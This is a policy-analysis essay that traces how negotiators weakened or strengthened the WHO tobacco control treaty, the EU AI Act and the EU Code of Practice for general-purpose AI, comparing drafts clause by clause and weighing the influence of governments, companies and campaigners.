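| "Light" and similar terms | Banned if they suggest less harm | Banned if they suggest less harm | No false impression of less harm, which "may include" these terms |
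| Health warnings | With a picture | With a picture | Picture optional, but at least 30% of the pack's main faces |
| Advertising | Banned if aimed at under-18s, otherwise strictly limited | Reduced, with a view to ending it | Comprehensive ban within five years, unless the constitution prevents it |
| Lawsuits and compensation | Left blank | Legislate or promote existing laws | Consider legislating, where necessary |
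| Industry influence on health policy | No general duty | Avoid improper interference | Protect policy from the industry's interests |

The clause on "light" cigarettes changed most clearly in the direction Japan wanted. The January 2001 draft required governments to take appropriate measures to keep such terms off packs if they suggested a product was less harmful. The word "appropriate" let each government decide which measures were suitable, and a reference to its means and capabilities let it plead a lack of money or staff.

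In 2002 Japan proposed that governments should act "in accordance with national law" to ensure that terms such as "mild" did not make a product seem less harmful. Under that wording, a government could allow "mild" on a pack that also carried a disclaimer. This mattered to Japan Tobacco, which sold a brand called Mild Seven.

WHO's July 2002 draft kept the ban on the terms and required "effective" measures instead of appropriate ones. But it added the reference to national law, which a government can cite if its existing laws stand in the way. It also allowed "other measures" as an alternative to legislation, so official guidelines might be enough. A Japanese foreign ministry official told Assunta and Chapman that changing the law would take many years and that guidelines would be quicker.

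The final version prohibits false impressions and adds that these "may include terms such as" light or mild, as quoted by the Framework Convention Alliance (2007), a coalition of health groups. The duty not to mislead smokers is still binding, but the word "may" lets a government argue that "mild" does not mislead anyone in its own market. Governments also got three years to comply.

The clause on health warnings became weaker in one way and stronger in another. Japan proposed that a warning "may" include a picture, and the final text made pictures optional. Japan then chose warnings with words only. The final text also set a minimum size for warnings, which the July 2002 draft had not.

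Japan wanted the final session to delete the clause on lawsuits and compensation, and only partly succeeded. The clause stayed in the treaty as a duty to consider legislation, which a government can meet by considering a new law and deciding against it.

Assunta and Chapman conclude that the treaty was far weaker than the chair's original text and that Japan played a significant part in weakening it. The first conclusion is right about "light" cigarettes but not about advertising. Japan may not have been decisive, because they list nine other countries that also wanted a broad treaty, including the United States, Germany, China and India. Assunta also chaired the Framework Convention Alliance, which had campaigned for a strict treaty, as the study discloses.

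### What governments and health groups strengthened

Seixas Corrêa called his July 2002 draft "a basket of best options", according to *Draft treaty on tobacco control released*. In Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Draft Text for International Tobacco Treaty is Disappointingly Weak* (2002), American health groups objected to the draft's trade provisions and its vague promise of "adequate protection" from smoke.

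The final text is stricter on both points. The July draft preserved all of a country's rights and duties under existing treaties, which would have included trade agreements. Negotiators removed that clause and added a line to the preamble about giving priority to public health. The preamble creates no duty by itself, so neither side clearly won on this point. Negotiators also removed the word "adequate", although governments still decide under national law where the protection applies.

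The final labelling and advertising clauses also dropped the reference to capabilities, which was still in them in July 2002. That March, the African countries had warned that it could become a loophole, and the South-East Asian countries had called it redundant.

The provision on advertising changed the most. Japan had wanted governments to "appropriately restrict" advertising, and neither chair's draft in the table contained a general ban. The final text requires one, except in countries whose constitutions rule it out, and those countries must still impose restrictions. Assunta and Chapman describe this as a choice between a ban and restrictions, which makes it sound more optional than it is. Even Japan Tobacco's international arm treated the ban as an obligation. Chan (2005), one of its vice presidents, disputed only the deadline in a letter about Hong Kong's plans, writing that the territory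 would comply if it legislated for a comprehensive ban before January 2011.

### What the tobacco companies tried

Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, some of which describe their plans for the treaty. For *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* (2012), Weishaar, Collin and colleagues reviewed more than 4,500 of these documents, analysed the 1,366 relevant ones, and read 34 earlier studies.

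Researchers identified eight arguments that tobacco companies used against the treaty. The companies said it would damage economies, distract poor countries from more urgent diseases, break trade rules, exceed WHO's authority, violate good governance, infringe national sovereignty and set a precedent for other industries, and they offered voluntary programmes as an alternative. Two private legal analyses for British American Tobacco (BAT) concluded that WHO had the authority to negotiate a treaty, but the company continued to question that authority publicly.

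Companies also looked for sympathetic governments. A consultancy working for Philip Morris sorted countries into leaders of the effort, supporters, swing states and those likely to veto or weaken the text. Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia seemed to become the industry's most useful allies. The companies encouraged trade and finance ministries to get involved, hired academics, placed articles in newspapers and asked for impact assessments that would slow the talks. BAT also worked through the International Tobacco Growers' Association (ITGA), which the industry had set up. A BAT manager wrote that the company should be "in the ITGA's driver's seat".

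Much of this seems to have failed. Weishaar and colleagues found no evidence that the voluntary programmes substantively affected the talks or that the delaying tactics worked particularly well. The assembly adopted the treaty in the month WHO's director general had set as the deadline years earlier. Few other industries seem to have believed they would be next. The companies may have been more successful at stirring up disputes between delegations, and Russia and Turkey did reject proposals to put the treaty above trade agreements.

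The two studies looked at different companies, so the findings of Weishaar and colleagues do not show that Assunta and Chapman exaggerated the industry's influence. Their study cites 119 industry documents, of which 112 came from BAT and Philip Morris and none from Japan Tobacco. A company that is half owned by a government also has less need to lobby it from outside.

### Stricter rules after adoption

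The parties to the treaty have since adopted eight sets of guidelines and a separate treaty against smuggling, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026). The guidelines on packaging restored much of what the negotiators had taken out. In its *Guidelines for implementation of Article 11*, the Conference of the Parties to the WHO FCTC recommends pictures in health warnings. It also says governments should prohibit the terms "light" and "mild", and adds "extra" and "ultra" to the list.

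The treaty's guidelines are only recommendations, but they can have legal consequences. *The WHO FCTC and global governance* (McInerney, 2018) describes a trade dispute in which Indonesia challenged an American ban on clove cigarettes. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but the World Trade Organization's panel still relied on its guidelines about flavourings as evidence that the ban could reduce smoking among young people.

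Nikogosian and Kickbusch (2016) report in *The Legal Strength of International Health Instruments* that 80 percent of the parties passed new tobacco laws or strengthened old ones after ratifying the treaty. They add that governments and courts have cited the treaty when tobacco companies challenged such laws. Nikogosian used to run the treaty's secretariat, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. Some of these countries would have legislated anyway. Funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation also helped. McInerney notes that they spent about $1 billion on tobacco control, much of it on policies in the treaty.

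Compliance is uneven because nobody can enforce the treaty. China still has not banned smoking in indoor public places, according to The Examination's *How industry capture of Filipino officials helped deadlock global tobacco control negotiations* (2025).

### Wide membership or strict rules

The case for the weaker text is that it brought in more countries. The treaty had 183 parties in March 2026. The Japanese foreign ministry official told Assunta and Chapman that many countries could never have ratified without flexible wording. In a 2003 commentary, The Japan Times also attributed the treaty's weak binding force to the need for wide participation. Japan was among the first 20 countries to ratify. A senior Japanese official wrote afterwards that the country needed no new legislation or spending to comply, so joining changed little there at first.

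A strict treaty might have achieved less, because the countries most willing to join would often have had strict laws already. If, say, 40 countries joined and 30 of them already met its terms, it would change the law in ten. A weaker treaty with 180 members would change the law in 18 countries if it led only one member in ten to act, although perhaps by less in each.

Tobacco also differs from shared fish stocks because a country that bans cigarette advertising protects its own people whatever its neighbours do. Willing governments can therefore mostly act alone, except against smuggling and cross-border advertising. A treaty is more useful for getting reluctant governments to act or helping a health ministry win an argument at home, but it can do neither in a country that doesn't join.

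But concessions don't always persuade a country to join. Wilkenfeld (2003) complained in *New Draft Text for International Tobacco Treaty Bows to U.S* that the January 2003 draft reflected American and industry positions that most countries had not supported. According to *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, by the Canadian anti-smoking group NSRA, the United States and Germany were the notable exceptions to the agreement when the last session ended. Germany later joined, but the United States never ratified, so any concessions to it weakened the text without adding a member.

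Japan might also have accepted a stronger treaty. Campaigners gave it more "Dirty Ashtray" awards than they gave any other country, and one group placed it in an "axis of evil". A former health ministry official said this shocked Japanese officials. A government that cares this much about its reputation may be reluctant to stay outside a treaty that nearly every other country has joined.

On some points, the negotiators could have both strictness and wide membership. The treaty encourages countries to go further than it requires, and willing members can sign stricter protocols. It also bars reservations, which let a country exempt itself from particular clauses. The Council of Europe's AI convention gives states more room to opt out. Wide membership probably achieved more than a small, strict treaty would have, but largely because the parties kept adding to the text.

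### Consensus at recent conferences

Adding to the text has become harder. The treaty allows three-quarters of the parties to adopt an amendment as a last resort, but they have adopted their guidelines by consensus. If they can't agree, the existing guidance stays in place, and after two decades it still has blank sections on the addictiveness and toxicity of tobacco products. This suits companies that would rather have no rules on the subject. The Examination reports that a Philip Morris International executive described avoiding guidelines on testing and reporting at the 2014 conference as a "great outcome".

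At the conference in Panama in February 2024, most countries wanted a group of health experts to help fill the gap. The Philippines, Jordan, Malawi, Zimbabwe, Guatemala and others blocked consensus, and after four days the conference postponed the decision. The Philippine health department had at first supported the expert group, but the agriculture department and an official in charge of the president's legislative agenda opposed it. A campaigner said that Jordan's health ministry had asked the country's delegation to support the experts, but that the delegation's head read out a different statement. Jordan's trade ministry said its position had always been to support a working group open to any country.

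These governments' argument deserves an answer, because tobacco-growing countries bear some of the costs of regulation and a committee of health experts may not give those costs much weight. But the Philippines proposed that the experts answer to a small group of countries instead of the whole conference. A lawyer for the conference warned that those countries could then control what the other parties heard from the experts.

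Some proposals passed in Panama despite the need for consensus. The Philippines objected until the last minute to new guidelines on cross-border tobacco advertising and the depiction of tobacco in entertainment, but Conference of the Parties to the WHO FCTC (2024) lists them as adopted. The conference also asked another expert group to study "forward-looking" measures, which go beyond the treaty's requirements.

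That group reported to the latest conference, in Geneva in November 2025. GATC (2025), an international alliance of health groups, praised its work and wanted countries to share their experience of such measures without commissioning more expert studies. On the fourth day, debate over the report and a draft decision lasted until the evening, according to *COP11 Day 4* (2025), by the American anti-smoking group ASH. The unfinished guidance on the contents of tobacco products was also on that day's agenda.

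## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, exists in four well-documented versions: the Commission's proposal, the position of the governments in the Council, the Parliament's position and the adopted law. Critics often call the adopted law watered down, and some of its clauses are weaker than in all three earlier versions. Others are stricter than the Commission proposed but weaker than the Parliament wanted.

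The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, although a qualified majority would have been enough. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Trilogues began the same day, and the fifth produced a deal in December 2023. The law entered into force in August 2024.

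All four versions sort AI by risk. They ban a few uses, such as some kinds of "social scoring". They allow high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but require the companies that make them to manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. Most other AI is subject to few or no requirements.

| | Proposal, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Law, 2024 |
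|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | No special duties | High-risk requirements, once the Commission has adapted them | Risk and documentation duties for all foundation models | Documentation and copyright duties for most models, risk duties for the most capable |
| Systems on the high-risk list | Always high-risk | Exempt if their output is "purely accessory" | Exempt if they pose no significant risk, after notice to an authority | Exempt if they pose no significant risk and meet one of four conditions |
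| Live facial recognition by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned | Banned, with narrower exceptions than in the proposal |
| Excluded from the law | Purely military AI | Military, defence and national security | Purely military AI | Purely military, defence and national security uses |

### Duties on general-purpose models

Under the Commission's proposal, a company that built a recruitment tool on someone else's model would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, while the model's maker would usually have had no duties. The Council was the first to address this. France, which chaired the governments' talks as holder of the Council's rotating presidency, drafted requirements for general-purpose systems. Member states discussed the draft on 17 May 2022 (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements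 for general purpose systems*), six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) required a general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose to meet the high-risk requirements. But these would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, a follow-up rule that a committee of member states votes on. A provider could also avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. The governments preferred an implementing act partly because they would "keep the final say".

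The Parliament wrote the duties into the law itself and applied them to "foundation models". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Every provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test its model, limit the model's energy use and register it in an EU database. Small developers and open-source projects would have had the same duties as the largest companies.

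### The dispute of late 2023

By the fourth trilogue, on 24 October 2023, the negotiators had still not agreed on how to regulate these models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected binding duties of this kind and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. They argued that the risks come from how people use a model, and that strict rules would hold back European developers. Prominent European developers included Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

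France, Germany and Italy had a strong bargaining position in the Council because they needed only one more country to block the law. Blocking a law there takes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and these three have nearly half.

Their argument had some merit, since compliance costs are harder for a small company to bear than for Google. But a company that builds on a model often can't inspect or repair it, so a rule that covers only the final product can give that company duties it can't meet. The Council's Spanish presidency made a similar argument, saying that both institutions wanted to divide responsibilities more fairly between the makers of models and the companies that use them.

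The presidency offered a compromise on 28 November in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency assured governments that the text contained "only very limited obligations" and introduced codes of practice. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable or widely used ones, would also have to assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The adopted law keeps this structure but changes several details.

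| | Presidency's compromise, November 2023 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power above which a model is presumed to have the most advanced capabilities | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Enough for a presumption of significant reach, which triggers the stricter duties | A factor in the Commission's decision whether to designate a model |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
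| How the Commission updates the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts, which the Parliament can veto |

The computing threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The negotiators set it at a tenth of the level the presidency had proposed, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is above the law's threshold but would have been below the presidency's. But they also dropped the automatic test for business users and exempted ordinary models from mandatory evaluations. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, still considers the threshold much too high. That criticism concerns how many models the law covers, and it could be right even though the negotiators lowered the threshold.

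France, Germany and Italy got codes, but only as a way to comply with binding duties. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The code of practice, finished in 2025, details what the duties require.

The final rules on general-purpose models are stronger than the proposal, which had none. They are weaker in scope than the Parliament's position, because most providers do not have to assess and reduce risks as the Parliament would have required. But the maximum fines are higher. The Commission can fine model providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while the Parliament had asked for 2 percent or €10 million.

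### When a listed system is not high-risk

The Commission's proposal listed sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. Every system intended for one of those uses counted as high-risk. This rule was simple, but it could cover trivial software. A program that only sorted job applications by language might have needed the same paperwork as one that ranked the candidates.

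The Council added an exemption for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to pose a significant risk. It left the Commission to define "purely accessory" later. The Parliament accepted an exemption but wanted any provider that considered its listed system harmless to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to object.

The negotiators settled the mechanism on 24 October 2023. Under the law as first enacted, a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of these conditions:

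- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability, is always high-risk. The program that sorts applications by language could therefore qualify for the exemption, but the one that ranks candidates almost certainly could not.

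The provider makes this judgement itself, and no authority has to review its reasons before the system is sold. The provider does have to document those reasons and register the system in an EU database before selling it. An authority can later overrule the judgement, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

The law is weaker than the proposal, which had no exemption. It is less clearly weaker than the Parliament's version, which had an advance check that the law lacks but relied on a general test of "significant risk". The law adds specific conditions and the rule on profiling, and it might work better than the Parliament's version if authorities would have been too busy to examine notifications within three months. This has been hard to test so far because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postpone the high-risk duties, according to the Future of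 Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

The Council said the exemption was meant to avoid catching systems unlikely to violate fundamental rights or cause other serious harm. Ponce Del Castillo, a trade union researcher, warned in Social Europe's *The AI Act* that the conditions might exempt some risky systems. Both could be right, because the exemption spares honest providers needless work but also gives dishonest ones a reason to describe their products as preparatory.

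The Council deleted three uses from the list: police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics and checking the authenticity of travel documents. It added two others, critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. The final law kept all five changes.

### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a database in real time. The Commission proposed banning police from using it in public places, with exceptions. Slides about the proposal in the files of the Council of the EU list four banned practices and label all but this one "absolute" prohibitions. The day before publication, 40 members of the Parliament had called for a complete ban on such technology in public spaces, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*.

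The Council kept the proposal's overall approach but widened the exceptions. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* describes the Council's position as aligned with the proposal, which is true of the approach but not the exceptions. The Commission would have allowed police to act on a threat only if it was "imminent". The Council removed that word and added threats to critical infrastructure and a wider range of crimes.

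The Parliament removed all the exceptions and extended the ban beyond the police. It also wanted to ban several related practices, including most uses of facial recognition on recorded footage and much predictive policing. The presidency of the Council of the EU wrote in a note of 24 November 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, that member states had "very limited flexibilities" on this subject and that police must be able to keep using AI in their "vital work".

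The presidency suggested that governments accept bans on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and on emotion recognition at work and in schools. In exchange, other practices that the Parliament wanted to ban, such as emotion recognition elsewhere, would go on the high-risk list. Around the same time, Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that the Parliament was seriously considering limited live identification in return for other concessions.

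The final deal roughly followed these lines. The law lets police use live facial recognition for three purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these as narrow exceptions that each member state can choose whether to allow.

| | Proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for victims | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing persons |
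| Preventing threats | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | The same threats to life or safety, or a genuine terrorist threat |
| Finding suspects | 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Urgent use without prior authorisation | Police may ask for it during or after use | Police must ask within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if refused |

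Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system and report each use to the authorities. The law is therefore stricter than the proposal on nearly every point, but much weaker than the ban the Parliament had voted for. A campaigner who compared it with that ban would reasonably call it a defeat.

The consequences of failed talks probably help explain why the Parliament gave way. Without the AI Act's ban, only data protection law and national rules would have limited police use of the technology. Governments that wanted the technology could accept that more easily than members of the Parliament who wanted to prohibit it. Lawmakers also hoped to finish before the European elections of June 2024. This explanation is an inference, because the decisive sessions took place behind closed doors.

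### National security

The Commission proposed to exclude from the Act only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The Council of the EU extended the exclusion to defence and national security, regardless of who carried out the work, including private contractors. The Parliament had kept the Commission's wording and, according to the Council's note of November 2023, appeared unable to accept the Council's version.

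The governments had a legal argument, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and the Commission's text may never have covered it. The presidency said an explicit exclusion was necessary because "some doubts may persist" about what national security includes. It proposed to protect the states' powers over "public security or national security", while keeping a full exclusion for military and defence activities.

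The AI Act exempts uses that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not exempt public security, which would have covered much ordinary police work. If an intelligence agency and a police force share a facial recognition system, the police still have to follow the Act.

On national security, the law is weaker than both the proposal and the Parliament's position, which were identical. How much weaker depends on how governments define national security. A government that treats monitoring protesters as a national security matter could avoid the limits on facial recognition altogether, although courts might not accept that classification.

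### What companies and campaigners got

The surviving statements of companies and campaigners allow a partial comparison between what they asked for and what they got. On 30 November 2022, BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' association, praised the Council's definition of AI and classification of high-risk systems, but was still "gravely troubled" by the law's overall direction. Microsoft (2023) sent recommendations for the trilogues the following September. Social Europe quotes a statement by 16 civil society groups against police use of AI surveillance.

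| Demand | Supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower high-risk classification | BusinessEurope | Adopted, with extra conditions |
| A definition of AI tied to certain techniques | BusinessEurope | Moved to a recital |
| No burdensome summaries of copyrighted training data | Microsoft | Rejected, with the format left to a later template |
| Fewer duties for models that are not commercially deployed | Microsoft | Partly adopted, for open-source models |
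| Assessments of the effects on fundamental rights | Civil society groups and the Parliament | Adopted for fewer organisations |
| Strict limits on police surveillance | Civil society groups | Partly adopted |

These matches don't prove influence. BusinessEurope, for example, praised those clauses 12 days after the governments' ambassadors had approved the Council's text, although it may have lobbied for them earlier.

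The definition of AI is an unusual case of relocation because it moved a limit on the law's scope instead of a duty. The Council wanted the article to cover only systems that use machine learning or "logic- and knowledge based approaches", which it said would give clear criteria for telling AI from ordinary software. The final article doesn't name any techniques. The draft in Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024) lists them in a recital, which also says that the definition should not cover systems running only on rules written by people. A company selling simple software can still cite the recital, but the Council's article would have given it more certainty.

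Microsoft lost most clearly on training data. It argued that EU copyright law already allows companies to mine works for data unless the rights holder opts out, and that requiring a summary of training data would be disproportionate. But authors can't easily find out whether a developer has respected their opt-out without knowing what the developer used. The law requires a public summary of all training content, not only the copyrighted works covered by the Parliament's version.

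Microsoft asked for duties such as registration and quality management to be removed for models that nobody deploys commercially. It cited recitals in the Parliament's own text that favoured a tailored approach to open-source AI. The law exempts open-source models from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

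Civil society groups also had a mixed result. Social Europe credits their pressure for the duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Parliament had adopted that duty in June, before the 16 groups issued their statement, so the statement can't have been the origin of the duty, but may have helped to save it. The Council's position contained no such duty, but the presidency told governments that some version was "absolutely necessary" for a deal and offered one that was "relatively light and easy to comply with". This version applied mainly to public bodies and private companies providing services of general interest, and the presidency suggested dropping a six-week consultation with affected groups. The law largely follows this approach, but also covers credit scoring and life and health insurance.

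Some of the Parliament's other proposals appear only in the law's recitals and annexes, not in its articles. The Parliament had wanted everyone who develops or uses AI to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, including transparency and human oversight. The law describes such principles in a recital and encourages companies to apply them voluntarily. The Parliament had also proposed a duty to design models so that they use less energy. This became a requirement, in an annex, to document how much energy they use.

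The Act leaves much of the detail on high-risk systems to technical standards. For instance, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves European standards bodies to define that for particular products. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The Commission had proposed this arrangement in 2021, so the Parliament and the Council didn't weaken the law by keeping it. But it gives companies with the staff to sit on standards committees another chance to influence the rules, after most campaigners have moved on.

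The maximum fine rose during the talks, from the 6 percent of worldwide turnover that the Commission proposed to 7 percent for banned practices. But governments obtained lower limits for small companies, whose maximum fine is a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of up to €140,000 for a banned practice, not €35 million. Ponce Del Castillo fears this will lead large companies to hand their riskiest projects to start-ups. She calls the whole law "a deregulatory regulation". That is hard to reconcile with the EU having had no general AI law before, but it makes more sense if the law is compared with the text that the Parliament adopted in June 2023.

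## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act leaves most of the details of its duties on "systemic risks" to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after three public drafts. The experts who wrote it weakened some commitments and tightened others during drafting. They also moved several risks to fundamental rights into an optional list, but partly reversed this in the final text.

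### Who wrote it and who commented

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It chose them for their expertise and lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office initially leaned towards drafting the code in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

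About 1,000 participants attended the first plenary meeting in September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, and only 4 percent were model providers. But providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, because they know best which measures they can carry out. After the first draft, CSIS predicted that the most important exchanges would probably happen in these workshops. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offered dedicated workshops to providers and member states. The chairs were still planning separate workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on other firms' models.

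Everyone could comment in writing, but answers had to be short. The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, and participants had until 28 November to respond through a survey, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Answers about the list of risks were limited to 500 characters, or around 80 words. The same limit applied to a question on how the code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Answers about copyright could run to 2,000 characters, and participants could attach documents.

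The AI Office kept the answers confidential, so outsiders can't match most requests with the changes that followed. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), released in December, partly makes up for this. Unlike anything trilogues produce, it has boxes where the chairs explain why they changed particular commitments and sometimes say whose feedback they were answering.

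The chairs proposed the code. The AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states' authorities sit, had to assess whether it was adequate. Each provider then decided whether to sign. A provider couldn't block the code by refusing, but a code that few providers signed would achieve little, so the chairs had a reason to anticipate what providers would accept.

### How the drafts changed

| Item | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Outcome |
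|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Main risk list | Main risk list | Optional list | Providers must consider it but may rule it out | Relocated, partly restored |
| Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Providers must consider them | Optional list | Providers must consider them but may rule them out | Relocated, largely restored |
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Required in limited cases | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with two exceptions | Kept and made more precise |
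| Public transparency | Publication of safety documents suggested | Publication required, with redactions | Relevant information, where necessary | Summaries, where necessary | Weakened |
| Copyright | 12 sub-measures | 11 measures | 6 measures | 5 measures | Core kept, some checks dropped |

The December draft is the best baseline for most items, because the first draft was often too vague about what companies would have had to do.

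### The optional risks

The main list of risks matters because, for each risk on it, a provider has to test and analyse its model, decide how much risk is acceptable, and reduce the risk if it is too high.

The first draft listed six systemic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024): cyberattacks, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The December draft treated automated research as part of losing human oversight and kept the other five. It also had a second list of risks, including privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, that providers would "commit to considering" when they looked for further systemic risks.

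In March 2025 the chairs moved discrimination from the main list to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", which made it optional instead of mandatory. The appendix also included privacy and the two kinds of abusive image. The change was smaller for the images, which had never been on the main list, but providers were no longer clearly committed to considering them.

The chairs acknowledged that these risks were serious but argued that other laws dealt with them better, naming four. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, responded to the argument about each law in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

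| Law the chairs cited | Gap according to CDT |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's rules on AI systems | Many systems built on a model are not high-risk, and their makers often can't fix a fault in the model |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Whether it applies to a given model has to be decided case by case |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
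| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

CDT's argument is stronger, because a law that covers some uses of a model doesn't require the model's provider to look for discrimination before release. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards directly instead of only certifying each car built with them.

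The AI Act's definition of systemic risk gave the chairs a stronger argument, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much weaker models also discriminate, so discrimination arguably isn't specific to advanced ones. But the same definition lists negative effects on fundamental rights among the harms it covers. CDT argued that the most advanced models multiply existing risks because so many products depend on them. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds generally, some discrimination gets worse with capability.

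Sixteen organisations and experts, including 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, put the case to the Commission in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They replied to another argument from the chairs, that the code would be easier to follow if it resembled the safety frameworks many companies already used. According to the letter, only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited made a meaningful attempt to deal with human rights and child abuse material. Copying the others would therefore have left the same gaps in the code.

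The letter also cited support from the Act's negotiators for the Parliament and the Council's Spanish presidency, who had written to the Commission on 25 March 2025 to reject the chairs' reading of "systemic risk". The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they had intended, but a court would start from the words they adopted, which are ambiguous. Several of the passages that critics relied on, including one that mentions harmful bias, are in recitals rather than articles. If the negotiators had put discrimination in an article, the chairs would have had much less room to make it optional.

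Some companies disliked the list too, so the dispute wasn't simply between companies and campaigners. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that it still had the concerns it had raised about the selected risks in response to the first draft. CDT (2024), responding to that same draft, had complained that the list favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harms to fundamental rights.

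### What the final text did

The final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this list. But the chapter no longer leaves the other risks in an appendix of optional ones. It requires providers to follow a procedure for finding further systemic risks:

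1. The provider lists risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk, including whether the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic. Those go through the same assessment as the four named risks.

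Suppose employers use a model to rank job applicants, and it ranks people lower if they write in a particular dialect. Under the December draft, the provider would have had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk from the start. Under the final code, the provider has to put discrimination on its initial list of risks, but could then argue that older and weaker models have the same bias. If that argument holds, the provider does not have to treat the discrimination as a systemic risk. The argument is much harder to make if tests show that the bias grows as models become more capable.

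On discrimination, the final text is therefore weaker than the December draft but stricter than the March one. On abusive images, it is close to the December draft, which also required providers to consider them without presuming they were systemic. The improvement over March may be smaller than it looks, because CDT itself says the March draft already told providers to consider the optional risks where they were reasonably foreseeable. The main improvement is that providers must now include the rights-related risks in a procedure they carry out and report to the AI Office, which can question a decision to rule one out.

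The final code also looks stricter when compared with what companies were already doing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* finds that the code makes companies consider more kinds of risk than they did before.

### Outside evaluation

The first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or other evaluators, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. This went beyond the Act, which mentions outside testing only in a recital, as one option alongside internal testing. The draft moved outside testing from a recital into a commitment, whereas such moves usually go the other way. But "sufficient" was too vague to establish how much testing was required.

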